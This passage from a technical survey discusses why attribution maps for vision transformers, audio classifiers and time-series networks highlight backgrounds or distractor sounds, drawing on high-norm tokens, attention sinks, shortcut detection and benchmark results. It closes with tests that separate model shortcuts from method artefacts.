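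The giant DINOv2 model fits the original account best. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, high-norm tokens also hold more global information than ordinary tokens and are clearly worse for reconstructing pixels. It is hard to tell whether they lose position information, because even ordinary tokens contain so little of it. Swin and PVT, which process an image in stages of decreasing resolution, behave differently. In PVT, position can be predicted perfectly from high-norm tokens, and these tokens are less useful for classification than ordinary ones.

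A bright background token in one of these staged networks therefore does not necessarily store global information. It is not yet known whether registers would help in these networks, because Baxevanakis and colleagues could test them only in DINOv2, the one network with a public version trained with registers. They also do not explain why high-norm tokens arise.

### Attention sinks

Language models show a similar pattern. Jiang and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2024) with finding that these models give excessive attention to a few high-norm tokens, and with naming them attention sinks. The sink is often the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

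A second explanation for bright background tokens in images is that the network may need a place for unused attention more than it needs storage. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons responsible for these tokens in OpenCLIP without moving their activity to another token, ImageNet performance dropped by about 20%. But they also report that a constant bias added to the attention step can replace the token, which suggests that the network can do without the token's image-specific information. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that giving DINOv2's registers to the final classifier did not improve its accuracy, so the registers may only duplicate what the other tokens contain. The two explanations are compatible, since a token could both absorb unused attention and store information.

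Sinks can also spread from one model to another. LLaVA answers questions about images by passing a vision transformer's tokens to a language model, and the high-norm image tokens also attracted the language model's attention. Moving the high norms to an added token cleaned up the maps and left LLaVA's average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had attended to the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera.

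### CLIP maps that favour the background

CLIP can also produce a map by scoring each patch token on its similarity to a text such as "dog". *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) found that these maps tend to score the background higher than the object. According to the paper, this happens because the pooling step, which combines the patch features into one vector for the whole image, shifts features to regions with the opposite meaning. One remedy replaces this step with a masked form of max pooling, and a simpler one reverses the scores.

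CLIP's training compares the text only with the pooled image vector, so an individual patch token need not resemble the text that describes its patch. A similarity map that highlights the lawn instead of the dog is therefore weak evidence that CLIP recognises dogs by the lawn.

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), the paper that introduced "CLIP Surgery", examines another problem, spots of high similarity in unexpected places. It attributes them to redundant features. CLIP can recognise many categories, but only a few of its features matter for any one of them, and the rest contribute to the similarity regardless of the text.

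The remedy estimates this shared part and subtracts it. Suppose two features of a grass patch contribute 1 and 3 to its similarity with "dog", and the same amounts to its similarity with "cat". The averages over both texts are 1 and 3, and subtracting them leaves zero for both animals. If a dog patch has contributions of 4 and 3 for "dog" and 0 and 3 for "cat", the averages are 2 and 3, which leaves 2 for "dog" and −2 for "cat". The actual method gives more weight to categories that are obviously present when it computes the average. It subtracts the same amount for every category, so it changes the map but cannot change which category scores highest at a patch, and it doesn't improve the classification.

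High-norm tokens may explain some of the spots, since CLIP has them too. The CLIP Surgery paper appeared a few months before Darcet and colleagues described these tokens.

### Attention weights and their gradients

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value another token receives, but not how that value affects the output. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a background token whose value adds nothing to the logit for "cat", and 0.2 to a cat token whose value would add 5 at a weight of 1. The logit is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. The attention map shows the background four times as brightly as the cat. The gradients of the logit with respect to the two weights are 0 and 5, so a map of these gradients highlights only the cat.

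*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that describe images one word at a time. For each word, the method computes the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the attention on the image tokens in every layer. It gives more weight to heads whose largest gradient for an image token exceeds their largest for a text token, and ignores the other heads. A second filter reduces the influence of words such as "the", which the model can predict from the text alone.

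In example images from Bousselham and colleagues, raw attention marked spots in empty background where the gradients were negligible. They conclude that these tokens do not drive the choice of word, which goes a little too far. In the example above, removing the background token would raise the cat's weight from 0.2 to 1, because the weights must add up to 1, and the logit would rise from 1 to 5. The background token therefore lowers the logit even though the slope for its weight is zero. OpenCLIP's performance also dropped when Jiang and colleagues silenced the responsible neurons, which suggests that such tokens matter to the network. Only the claim that their pixels are irrelevant to the word is well supported.

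On photographs with object outlines, LLaVA's raw attention placed 16% of its attribution inside the objects and rollout placed 11%. DEX-AR, which uses gradients, did better at 28%, but most of its attribution still fell outside. For PaliGemma, another model of this type, DEX-AR placed 20% inside, less than Grad-CAM's 27%. Another test removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much harder the correct answer became to predict. With LLaVA on ImageNet, raw attention scored 2.17, close to DEX-AR's 2.31. The gap was wider with BakLLaVA, a related model, where raw attention scored 11.5 and DEX-AR 18.1.

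Some of DEX-AR's remaining background highlights may reflect real shortcuts. Its maps marked the tracks for "train", sky and water for boats, and grass and sky for sheep. Bousselham and colleagues suspect that the models learned these associations in training, but the maps alone cannot confirm this.

### Patch grids

Pixel-level maps for vision transformers have another fault, a regular grid that follows the patch borders. Every patch enters the network through the same learned weights, so the pattern of those weights can repeat across the map whatever the image shows. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) attribute the grid to this first step and to how attention moves information between patches.

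DAVE starts by leaving out part of the gradient. A transformer layer acts on its input $x$ like a matrix that itself depends on the input, $F(x) = L(x)\,x$, apart from a constant. Its derivative is therefore the sum of $L(x)$ and a term that accounts for how $L(x)$ changes with $x$. For example, if $F(x) = x^2$, then $L(x) = x$. At $x = 3$, the derivative is 6, of which 3 comes from $L$ and 3 from the change in $L$. DAVE keeps only the first part and multiplies it by the input, which gives 9, the same as the output, while multiplying the full gradient by the input would give 18.

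To remove the grid, DAVE rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates it back. It repeats this 50 times and averages the maps. The dog turns with the image while the patch grid stays fixed to the frame, so the dog's features line up once the maps are rotated back, but the grid lines fall at different angles and fade in the average.

On DeiT-III, DAVE put 82.4% of its attribution inside the objects' bounding boxes, compared with 67.3% for gradient times input and 81.9% for the best existing method, a form of relevance propagation designed for transformers. On the original vision transformer, that method scored 80.8% and DAVE 78.6%. DAVE's advantage is therefore mainly finer detail and stability. Because DAVE treats the attention weights as fixed, it gives no attribution to a region that affects the output only by changing those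 weights. Its averaging could also weaken the highlight on a shortcut that works only in one exact position, such as a mark in the corner of the frame.

### The same methods on different networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network, ResNet-50, was convolutional, and the other seven were transformers or hybrids. The study ranked the methods on each network by how often a map's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

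The bounding box is a lenient target, since a random point landed inside it 61% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of attribution from gradient methods and Grad-CAM that fell inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would have 18% of its attribution there.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 44% | 30% | 29% | 38% |
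| SmoothGrad | 46% | 40% | 37% | 45% |
| VarGrad (variance of noisy gradients) | 58% | 40% | 39% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 58% | 56% | 51% | 27% |

No method exceeded 60% on any of the eight networks. On Swin-B, the highest point of Grad-CAM's map was always in the bounding box, but about half of the attribution lay outside the object.

EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and lets every position draw on the whole image. Its final features varied about half as much across positions as Swin's, and Grad-CAM's highest point fell in the box only 55% of the time, less often than a random point. This resembles the problem with high-norm tokens, since a feature no longer mainly describes its own position. The networks ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the type of attention may not explain the whole difference.

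Rollout applied only to ViT-B/16, the one network in the study with a class token. Its maps changed less than any other method's when the researchers slightly altered the image, but they were nearly uniform and spread over the background. Their highest point was in the box 64% of the time, barely more than chance. Their stability is weak evidence that they are good maps, because a completely uniform map would be perfectly stable.

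An attribution map can locate an object correctly even when its scores are wrong. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing relevance-propagation rules to five transformers with stages of decreasing resolution. The scores should have added up to the logit, but deep in the networks the total either fell to exactly zero or grew to several times the correct value. The maps still had their highest points on the objects, so they passed the usual localisation test.

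## Distractor sounds in audio and time-series models

When a microphone records a bark over traffic, the two sounds add up in a single waveform. In *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) point out that a note's harmonics lie in separate bands of a spectrogram rather than in one connected region. If a method such as LIME groups neighbouring cells the way it groups pixels in an image, it will split one note among several patches and mix several sounds in one patch.

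Even a single cell can contain both the bark and the traffic. Suppose the bark alone would have an amplitude of 3 and the traffic alone 4. If their waves line up, the energy of the mixture is $(3+4)^2 = 49$. If they are opposed, it is $(3-4)^2 = 1$, and the average over all alignments is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. The attribution map gives this cell one score, which does not separate the two sounds. A ground-truth map has the same problem. If it assigns each cell to the louder sound, it counts this cell as traffic even if the model uses the bark's energy there.

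Haunschmid and colleagues separate a recording into its sources and switch whole sources on and off, which avoids relying on spectrogram cells that mix several sounds. When they trained a classifier to rely on drums, this method almost always identified the drums.

Masking methods also have to replace the sound they remove, usually with silence, and a model may react to that silence. For example, silencing the middle of one long ring leaves two short rings, so a model that counts rings may change its answer from 1 to 2. An abrupt cut also produces a click with energy at many frequencies.

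### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the activity of many brain regions over several minutes. A recurrent network reads it one step at a time and passes a summary, the hidden state $h_t$, to the next step. It computes its output from the state at the last step, $h_T$. The gradient for an input at step $t$ therefore has to pass through every later state:

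$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $J_i$ is the slope of the state $h_i$ with respect to the state before it. If these factors are typically below 1, the gradient shrinks exponentially with distance from the end. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used recurrent network, slows this shrinkage with a memory. At each step, a "forget gate" multiplies the memory's contents by a number between 0 and 1. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that the gradient for an early step depends mainly on this gate. ("Saliency" is another word for attribution.) If the gate is always 0.95, an input 30 steps before the end keeps 21% of its influence, and one 69 steps before the end keeps 3%.

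To test this, Ismail and colleagues generated noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They added 1 to a box of informative features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then scored how well gradient maps overlapped with the input, with higher scores being better. The table compares a standard LSTM with their modified version.

| Steps with the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified accuracy | Modified overlap |
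|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The result for the early box is weak evidence about attribution, because the LSTM was barely better than guessing and may not have learned to use the signal. The middle box is better evidence, because the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time and so must have used steps 30 to 70, yet its map did not highlight them. The size of the overlap is hard to interpret, though, because the formula compares the map with the absolute values of the whole input, including the noise. Even a map that highlighted only the box could not reach an overlap of 1.

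A simple linear model shows how a network can be accurate even when its attribution map mostly highlights irrelevant steps. Suppose the model adds up ten informative features over 100 steps, with weights that shrink by 5% for each step further from the end. The signal has strength 1 in steps 31 to 70, and every step contains noise of variance 1. The signal contributes 37 to the output, while the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the sign of the output is almost always right. But only 19% of the gradient map's mass lies on the steps with the signal, and the other 81% is misplaced. Changing a late noise value moves the output more than the same change to the signal, so the misplaced mass reflects how the model works and is not an artefact of the attribution method.

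At each step, the modified network, called input-cell attention, receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, which gives early inputs a shorter path to the output. In brain scans of people performing tasks, the standard LSTM's map highlighted only the last few steps, while the modified network's map showed no such bias. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer objected that the LSTM itself still has a vanishing gradient. Like DiET, input-cell attention does not improve the map of a network already in use.

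### Informative times and informative features

Attribution maps for time-series networks can also highlight the right moment but the wrong measurement. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten attribution methods on 70 synthetic data sets, each with 50 features and 50 time steps. They varied the position and size of the box of informative features and time steps, and used seven kinds of background, from independent noise to smooth oscillations. The networks were two LSTMs, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which applies filters along the time axis. All the reported networks were more than 95% accurate.

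The maps often highlighted the informative time steps but marked nearly every feature within them. Feature-level recall was very high, and precision was very low. In a hospital record, a similar map might correctly highlight the minute when a patient's heart rate changed but also highlight temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level at that minute.

The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method. When Ismail and colleagues treated the whole series as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network, the gradient map could separate informative features from others at the same time step. A likely reason is that this network's filters cover small patches of neighbouring features, while a temporal convolutional network mixes all the features of a time step in its first layer. Ismail and colleagues do not recommend treating time series as images in general,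 because it often reduces accuracy.

Temporal saliency rescaling is a remedy that works with any attribution method. It masks one time step at a time, recomputes the map and adds up how much the scores change. For each step with a large enough change, it then repeats the process, masking one feature at a time. Each feature's final score is the product of the two changes. If masking a step changes the map by 4, and masking two of its features one at a time changes it by 3 and 0.2, the features score 12 and 0.8. The method improved the maps substantially, but it can require 2,550 extra maps for one input with 50 steps and 50 features.

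### Noise that only a frequency map reveals

A waveform is also a time series, but a single sample of it means little to a listener. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, convert a map of the samples into a map of frequencies without retraining the network. They write each sample $x_n$ as a sum of contributions $x_n^{(k)}$ from the frequencies $k$ and divide the sample's score $R_n$ in the same proportions:

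$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{x_n^{(k)}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

If a sample has a value of 5, with 4 from a low hum and 1 from speech, and its score is 10, the hum gets 8 and the speech gets 2. The total score over all frequencies equals the total score over all samples.

Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits from 60 people. For one network, they added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every "zero" but no other digit. Both networks were about 94% accurate, but the one trained with noise had learned to use it as a shortcut, labelling 98% of noisy recordings "zero" whatever digit the person said.

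Vielhaben and colleagues illustrated the difference with one spoken zero. In both networks' time maps, the attribution was spread fairly evenly over the digit. In the frequency maps, the ordinary network relied on the pitch of the voice and its harmonics, while the other network relied on frequencies below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The noise is present throughout the recording, so no moment stands out in a time map. The researchers conclude that only a frequency map can expose such a shortcut. That is slightly too strong, because the second network's time map also marked the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody was speaking.

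Vielhaben and colleagues tested attribution on a network that had to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal, so the correct frequencies were known. The share of positive attribution that fell on them dropped from 94% with very little noise to 80% with strong noise, although the network was still 99.7% accurate. The difference disappeared when they ignored frequencies above the range of the signal, so the extra misplaced attribution was on noise.

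Spectrogram maps did worse, even with little noise. When each window covered half the signal, 80% of the positive attribution fell on the correct frequencies, compared with only 36% when each window covered a tenth. Short windows cannot separate similar frequencies, and one of the four tones completed only half a cycle in the shortest window. A highlight slightly above or below a sound in a spectrogram may therefore come from the window length rather than the model.

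The method also cast doubt on a network that sorted heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map highlighted the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. The frequency map assigned much of the attribution to frequency zero, which is the average of the whole signal. Frequency zero scored highest for 44.3% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a shortcut, but the evidence is weaker than for the pink noise, which they planted themselves. The heartbeat recordings were padded to equal length, so the average may partly reflect a beat's duration, which could be medically relevant.

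### Mixtures with known parts

Researchers can mix sounds themselves and check whether a map highlights the right one. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which a network learned to detect a short burst of noise in recorded speech. The researchers explained one prediction with GradSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between the input and a reference. The map clearly marked the burst and left out most of the speech before and after it.

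Even so, this map can have a low faithfulness score, a measure of how much the output changes when the parts a map ranks highest are removed. For audio, a common version is

$$FF = f(X)_c - f\bigl(X \odot (1-M)\bigr)_c$$

where $X$ is the spectrogram, $M$ is the map with values from 0 to 1, and $f(\cdot)_c$ is the output for the class. If the map gives the cells of the burst a value of 0.6, masking leaves 40% of their amplitude, and the network can still detect the noise. The score stays low although the map is in the right place.

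Gupta and colleagues then studied networks that detect computer-generated voices. They replaced each map with the whole phonemes, or individual speech sounds, that had the most attribution. With integrated gradients, this raised the average faithfulness score from 0.00001 to 0.10 for one speech generator and from 0.001 to 0.35 for another. But removing randomly chosen phonemes gave scores of 0.037 and 0.27. Much of the improvement, especially for the second generator, therefore came from removing whole phonemes, regardless of which ones the map had selected.

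*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) produces audio instead of a heat map. The method learns a dictionary of typical sound spectra from the training data and describes each recording as a combination of them, $X \approx WH$. The columns of $W$ are the spectra, and $H$ gives their strength over time. A second network estimates $H$ from the classifier's hidden layers and is trained to reproduce the classifier's output. The user hears audio rebuilt from only the spectra that contributed most to that output.

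For a dog barking over a crying baby, the resulting audio was almost entirely the dog, with a faint trace of the baby near the end. For a rooster mixed with white noise at 0 dB (equally strong signal and noise), the resulting audio had almost no noise. An ordinary attribution map for the rooster was brightest at the right frequencies, but it was so smooth that filtering with it let much of the noise through.

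These are individual examples, and a clean recording does not prove that the classifier ignored the other sound. The imitating network's top answer matched the classifier's on only 65.7% of clean test clips. The dictionary may also remove some of the white noise by itself, because it contains only spectra learned from ordinary sounds.

In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) present L-MAC, which trains a network to produce a mask that selects part of the audio. The classifier should give the same answer when it receives only the selected part and become less confident when it receives only the rest. They tested L-MAC on clips of 50 everyday sounds mixed with each other, with white noise and with speech. The noise and speech had half the power of the original sound (a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 dB).

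| Method | Faithfulness, white noise | Same answer, white noise | Faithfulness, speech | Same answer, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 0.33 | 86% | 0.33 | 83% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 51% | 0.28 | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 21% | 0.11 | 25% |
| Selecting everything | 0.34 | 100% | 0.35 | 100% |

"Same answer" is the share of clips for which the classifier's answer stays the same when it receives only the selected part. L-MAC's scores were close to those for selecting the whole spectrogram, although its masks covered only about 5% of it. L-MAC also did best when the added sound was another clip from the collection.

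However, L-MAC is trained directly to score well on such measures, and none of them depends on whether the mask lies in the right place. With white noise, the classifier was right only 38.6% of the time. If the noise caused a wrong answer, a mask that selected the noise would get a high score. The table therefore shows that L-MAC finds parts of the audio that are enough to produce the classifier's answer, but it doesn't show that L-MAC separates the original sound from the distractor.

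Paissan and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's maps barely changed when they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Sixt and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM does depend on the later layers of image classifiers, so its behaviour may differ between networks.

### Annotated events and a reversed ranking

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) directly checked whether explanations highlighted the right parts of a recording, using audio in which the start and end of each event are known. The tasks were to detect the word "little", to detect speech, music or dogs in everyday recordings, and to count the kicks in a sequence of ten drum hits.

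They cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 copies with 20% to 40% of the segments masked by either silence or random noise. As in LIME, they then trained a surrogate model to predict the classifier's log-odds, $\log(P_c/(1-P_c))$, based on which segments were masked. They compared three surrogates: linear regression, a linear model fitted by the rules for Shapley values (SHAP), and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

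Each map's score is its AUC, or AUROC, which here compares segments inside the event with segments outside it. All the methods scored well above chance, and the random forest was best on every task. Linear models cannot represent interactions between segments, such as when either of two barks is enough for the answer "dog". The random forest's segment scores have no sign, however, so they do not show whether a segment supports the answer or counts against it.

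For the word "little", every method had an AUC of almost 1. For the drums, part of the apparent error came from the ground truth, which included the nearly silent end of each kick. When Bolaños and colleagues kept only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick, the best method's AUC rose to almost 1, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

Noise was the better replacement for the drums, and silence for the everyday recordings. Bolaños and colleagues also had to change SHAP's usual rules, which fix the linear model's starting value at the classifier's output for a completely masked recording. Fixing it there made the maps significantly worse, perhaps because the classifier's output for such an unusual input is a poor guide to its behavior on real recordings.

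To test whether the maps could reveal a shortcut, they added a cough to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC of a happiness classifier rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests it had learned to use the coughs. Maps from the random forest located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

In one example, the attribution map for a classifier trained without coughs mainly marked the word "great", but also gave some weight to an added cough. A highlighted cough therefore does not prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. A tester also needs to compare this classifier with the one trained with coughs, or check how the answer changes when the cough is removed.

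Faithfulness scores don't require ground-truth locations, which take a lot of work to collect, but they ranked the methods differently from scores that use those locations. Bolaños and colleagues masked the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of segments and measured how far the classifier's score fell. SHAP was the best method for the drums by this measure but the worst by AUC. One possible reason is that masking a segment outside the kicks creates an unnatural gap that changes the count, so a map can gain faithfulness by marking segments that contain no kick. Bolaños and colleagues also cite the earlier finding that marking suppressors raises a map's faithfulness score.

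### Questions about overlapping sounds

Audio-language models answer written questions about recordings, so a distractor event is any sound the question does not ask about. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated ten-second scenes from isolated sounds and asked yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a dog barks before a door slams.

The benchmark has 7,000 items. Each of 1,000 original scenes has four questions about whether a sound is present, which sound comes first or how often one occurs. The other 3,000 items use altered scenes, for example with overlapping sounds, sounds in reverse order or a real recording in place of the neutral background noise. Morais and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Audio Flamingo Next and Kimi-Audio.

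They divided each recording into 20 windows of half a second and estimated a Shapley value $\phi_t$ for each window by silencing different sets of windows. The output to explain was the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no". If $G_T$ contains the windows with the target sound and $T$ is the total number of windows, the target's share of attribution $A_T$ and its density $D_T$ are

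$$A_T = \frac{\sum_{t \in G_T}|\phi_t|}{\sum_t |\phi_t|}, \qquad D_T = A_T\,\frac{T}{|G_T|}$$

A target that lasts for 20% of the recording and gets 30% of the attribution has a density of 1.5. Morais and colleagues call an answer "grounded" if the density is above 1.

When sounds overlapped, the distractor events received more attribution than the target in every model (43% to 47%, compared with 32% to 40%). These shares do not account for how long the sounds last. The durations of targets and distractors added up to about half of the recording. If the distractors took up 28% of the recording and the targets 22%, the attribution per second would be about the same for both.

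The parts of the recording outside all events received less than their share of time in every condition.

| Change to the scene | Share of time outside events | Share of attribution outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping sounds | 55% | 20–27% |
| Different background | 46% | 36–40% |
| One event removed | 64% | 43–55% |

Morais and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely too much on background. The evidence supports this for the stretches between events, but background sound continues during the events too. Silencing a window that contains a bark removes both the bark and the background, so the map attributes any influence of that background to the bark.

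Depending on the model, 67% to 73% of wrong answers were still grounded in the target. Morais and colleagues infer that the models usually find the relevant sound but fail to interpret it. But 69% to 73% of all answers were grounded, so wrong answers were grounded about as often as right ones. The results are also unclear on whether more attribution to the target goes with better answers. In two models, the target received more attribution when the answer was wrong, yet a statistical analysis of individual items found a small positive association in all five models.

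In 24% to 39% of cases, the answer was grounded but the target's attribution mostly pointed towards the wrong answer. This is partly because Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the recording and its output for silence, so when the answer is wrong, large contributions will often point towards it. The comparison with silence may also explain why attribution towards "yes" generally dominated, even when the right answer was "no". If a model already outputs "no" for a silent recording, adding sounds can mainly move it towards "yes".

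Changing the scenes provides evidence that does not depend on attribution. The models changed their answers in 9% to 20% of cases where the right answer stayed the same. When the right answer did change, the most responsive model, Qwen3-Omni, changed its answer only 46% of the time, and Audio Flamingo Next only 23%.

Morais and colleagues caution that their Shapley values are noisy because they used only 200 model runs per item, enough for fewer than five complete random orders of the 20 windows. They therefore draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of items and do not interpret differences in attribution share of less than about 0.05 between models. On the original scenes, the target's average share ranged from 0.259 to 0.306, so this measure does not distinguish the models, although their accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%. Random errors also move some grounded answers below the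 threshold and some ungrounded ones above it. Since most answers were grounded, Morais and colleagues think the true share of grounded wrong answers is probably higher than they measured. The results may also depend on the window length and on replacing windows with silence.

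## Testing whether the model or the map is at fault

A few experiments on the data, the model and the explanation method can narrow down the cause of a suspicious highlight. No single experiment separates all four causes, so it is best to use several together.

### Three questions about one highlight

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the attribution map marks the lawn.

To find out whether the backgrounds in a dataset predict the labels on their own, a tester can remove the animals from all the photographs, train a new classifier on what remains and see whether it does better than guessing.

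To test whether replacing the background changes the output, the tester keeps the original classifier, pastes the dog onto many other backgrounds and records the logit, which can change even when the label stays the same. Some of the backgrounds should come from other dog photographs and some from photographs of random classes. If the lawn is a shortcut, other dog backgrounds should work nearly as well, while random ones should lower the logit. If the lawn is a suppressor, both kinds change the logit by similar amounts. In the two-feature example, the inputs 4 and 3 give an output of 1. Pasting in a background with a distractor of 1 instead of 3 raises the output to 3, whatever class the background came from, because the new distractor doesn't match the one in the object's pixels.

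Does the highlight survive when random numbers replace the model's weights? If so, it does not depend on anything the model learned.

| Cause | Background alone predicts the label | Logit with a same-class background | Logit with a random-class background | Highlight with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | Changes little | Usually falls | Usually disappears |
| Suppressor | No | Moves up or down | Moves about as much | Usually disappears |
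| Leakage | No | Changes little | Changes little | Usually disappears |
| Method artefact | Yes or no | No change | No change | Often remains |

Almost any edit changes the logit a little, so the tester also needs to replace an equally large area that the map did not highlight. Even then, leakage and artefacts are hard to tell apart. Grad-CAM's maps usually change when the weights do, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the maps highlighted areas that could not affect the output. Pasting a second dog onto the highlighted grass may help distinguish the two. With leakage, the logit should change, because the network has learned to detect dogs there. It will stay the same if the output does not depend on that area at all.

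Some combinations fit more than one row. A lawn can be both a shortcut and a suppressor, in which case it predicts the label and both kinds of replacement make the model's predictions worse. A highlight can also remain after the weights are randomized even though the trained model uses the background. For example, a method that traces edges will mark a snowy treeline in any network, including one that has learned to detect snow.

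### How much natural backgrounds reveal

Natural backgrounds often predict the label. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, insect and fish. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. In one version, the researchers replaced the object with strips of the surrounding background. They avoided software that generates a plausible replacement, because it might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

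Networks trained on objects against black, which had never seen a natural background, still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly. A tester should therefore compare a network's accuracy on such images with that of a control like this one, as well as with chance.

To answer the second question, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes.

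| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The first network loses 19.9 percentage points when random backgrounds replace the original ones, but it loses 13.9 points even when the new backgrounds come from the right class. Rough edges around the pasted object and suppressors that no longer match the object may each explain part of that 13.9-point loss. Of the 19.9 points, only the remaining 6.0 depend on the background's class, compared with 14.3 points for the second network.

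Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks trained on the original images need the background to classify about 35% of them. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts every image that the network classifies correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background, including those where the pasting itself caused the error.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks in *Time for a Background Check!* and found that the more powerful ones extracted more information from backgrounds when the object was hidden, but also coped better when the background changed. A network may therefore be able to use a background, such as a lawn, without needing it to recognise the object.

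Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided pasting altogether by adding random noise to either the object or the background. Their data set, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with outlines of the objects. They measure relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

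where $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar{a}$ their average. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background does more harm.

Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background on average, but for ships, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. Adversarially trained ResNets had a much lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) than ordinary ones. Adversarial training made the gradient maps cleaner on BlockMNIST, so a method that cleans up maps does not necessarily reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds.

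Moayeri and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with the object outlines. The overlap was similar across networks whose RFS differed widely, so the maps alone would not have revealed these differences. The maps still helped find suspicious images. Sorting the photographs by how much attribution fell on the background turned up ships with highlighted water and birds with highlighted branches.

### When the background predicts the label but hardly matters

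A model does not necessarily rely heavily on a background that predicts the label. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six data sets of German traffic signs in 82 classes. Three placed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings.

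For signs seen from the front, 65.9% of one network's positive Shapley attribution fell on the sign after training with random surroundings, compared with 63.3% after training with the usual ones. Most comparisons between networks showed a difference in the same direction. With Grad-CAM the difference reached 13 percentage points, but it was reversed in two of nine comparisons.

The surroundings barely affected accuracy. The network trained on signs in their usual surroundings was 99.89% accurate on signs in those surroundings and 99.80% accurate on signs in random ones. The network trained with random surroundings had no association between signs and surroundings to learn, yet its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 99.88% to 99.83%.

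Changing the task affected the maps more. When Sielemann and colleagues trained the network only on triangular signs, the share of attribution on those signs rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. They suggest that a network trained to tell triangles from circles uses the area around the sign to find its outline, which is a sensible use of the background. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish, so having fewer classes may have contributed to the rise.

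### Empty backgrounds and unfamiliar inputs

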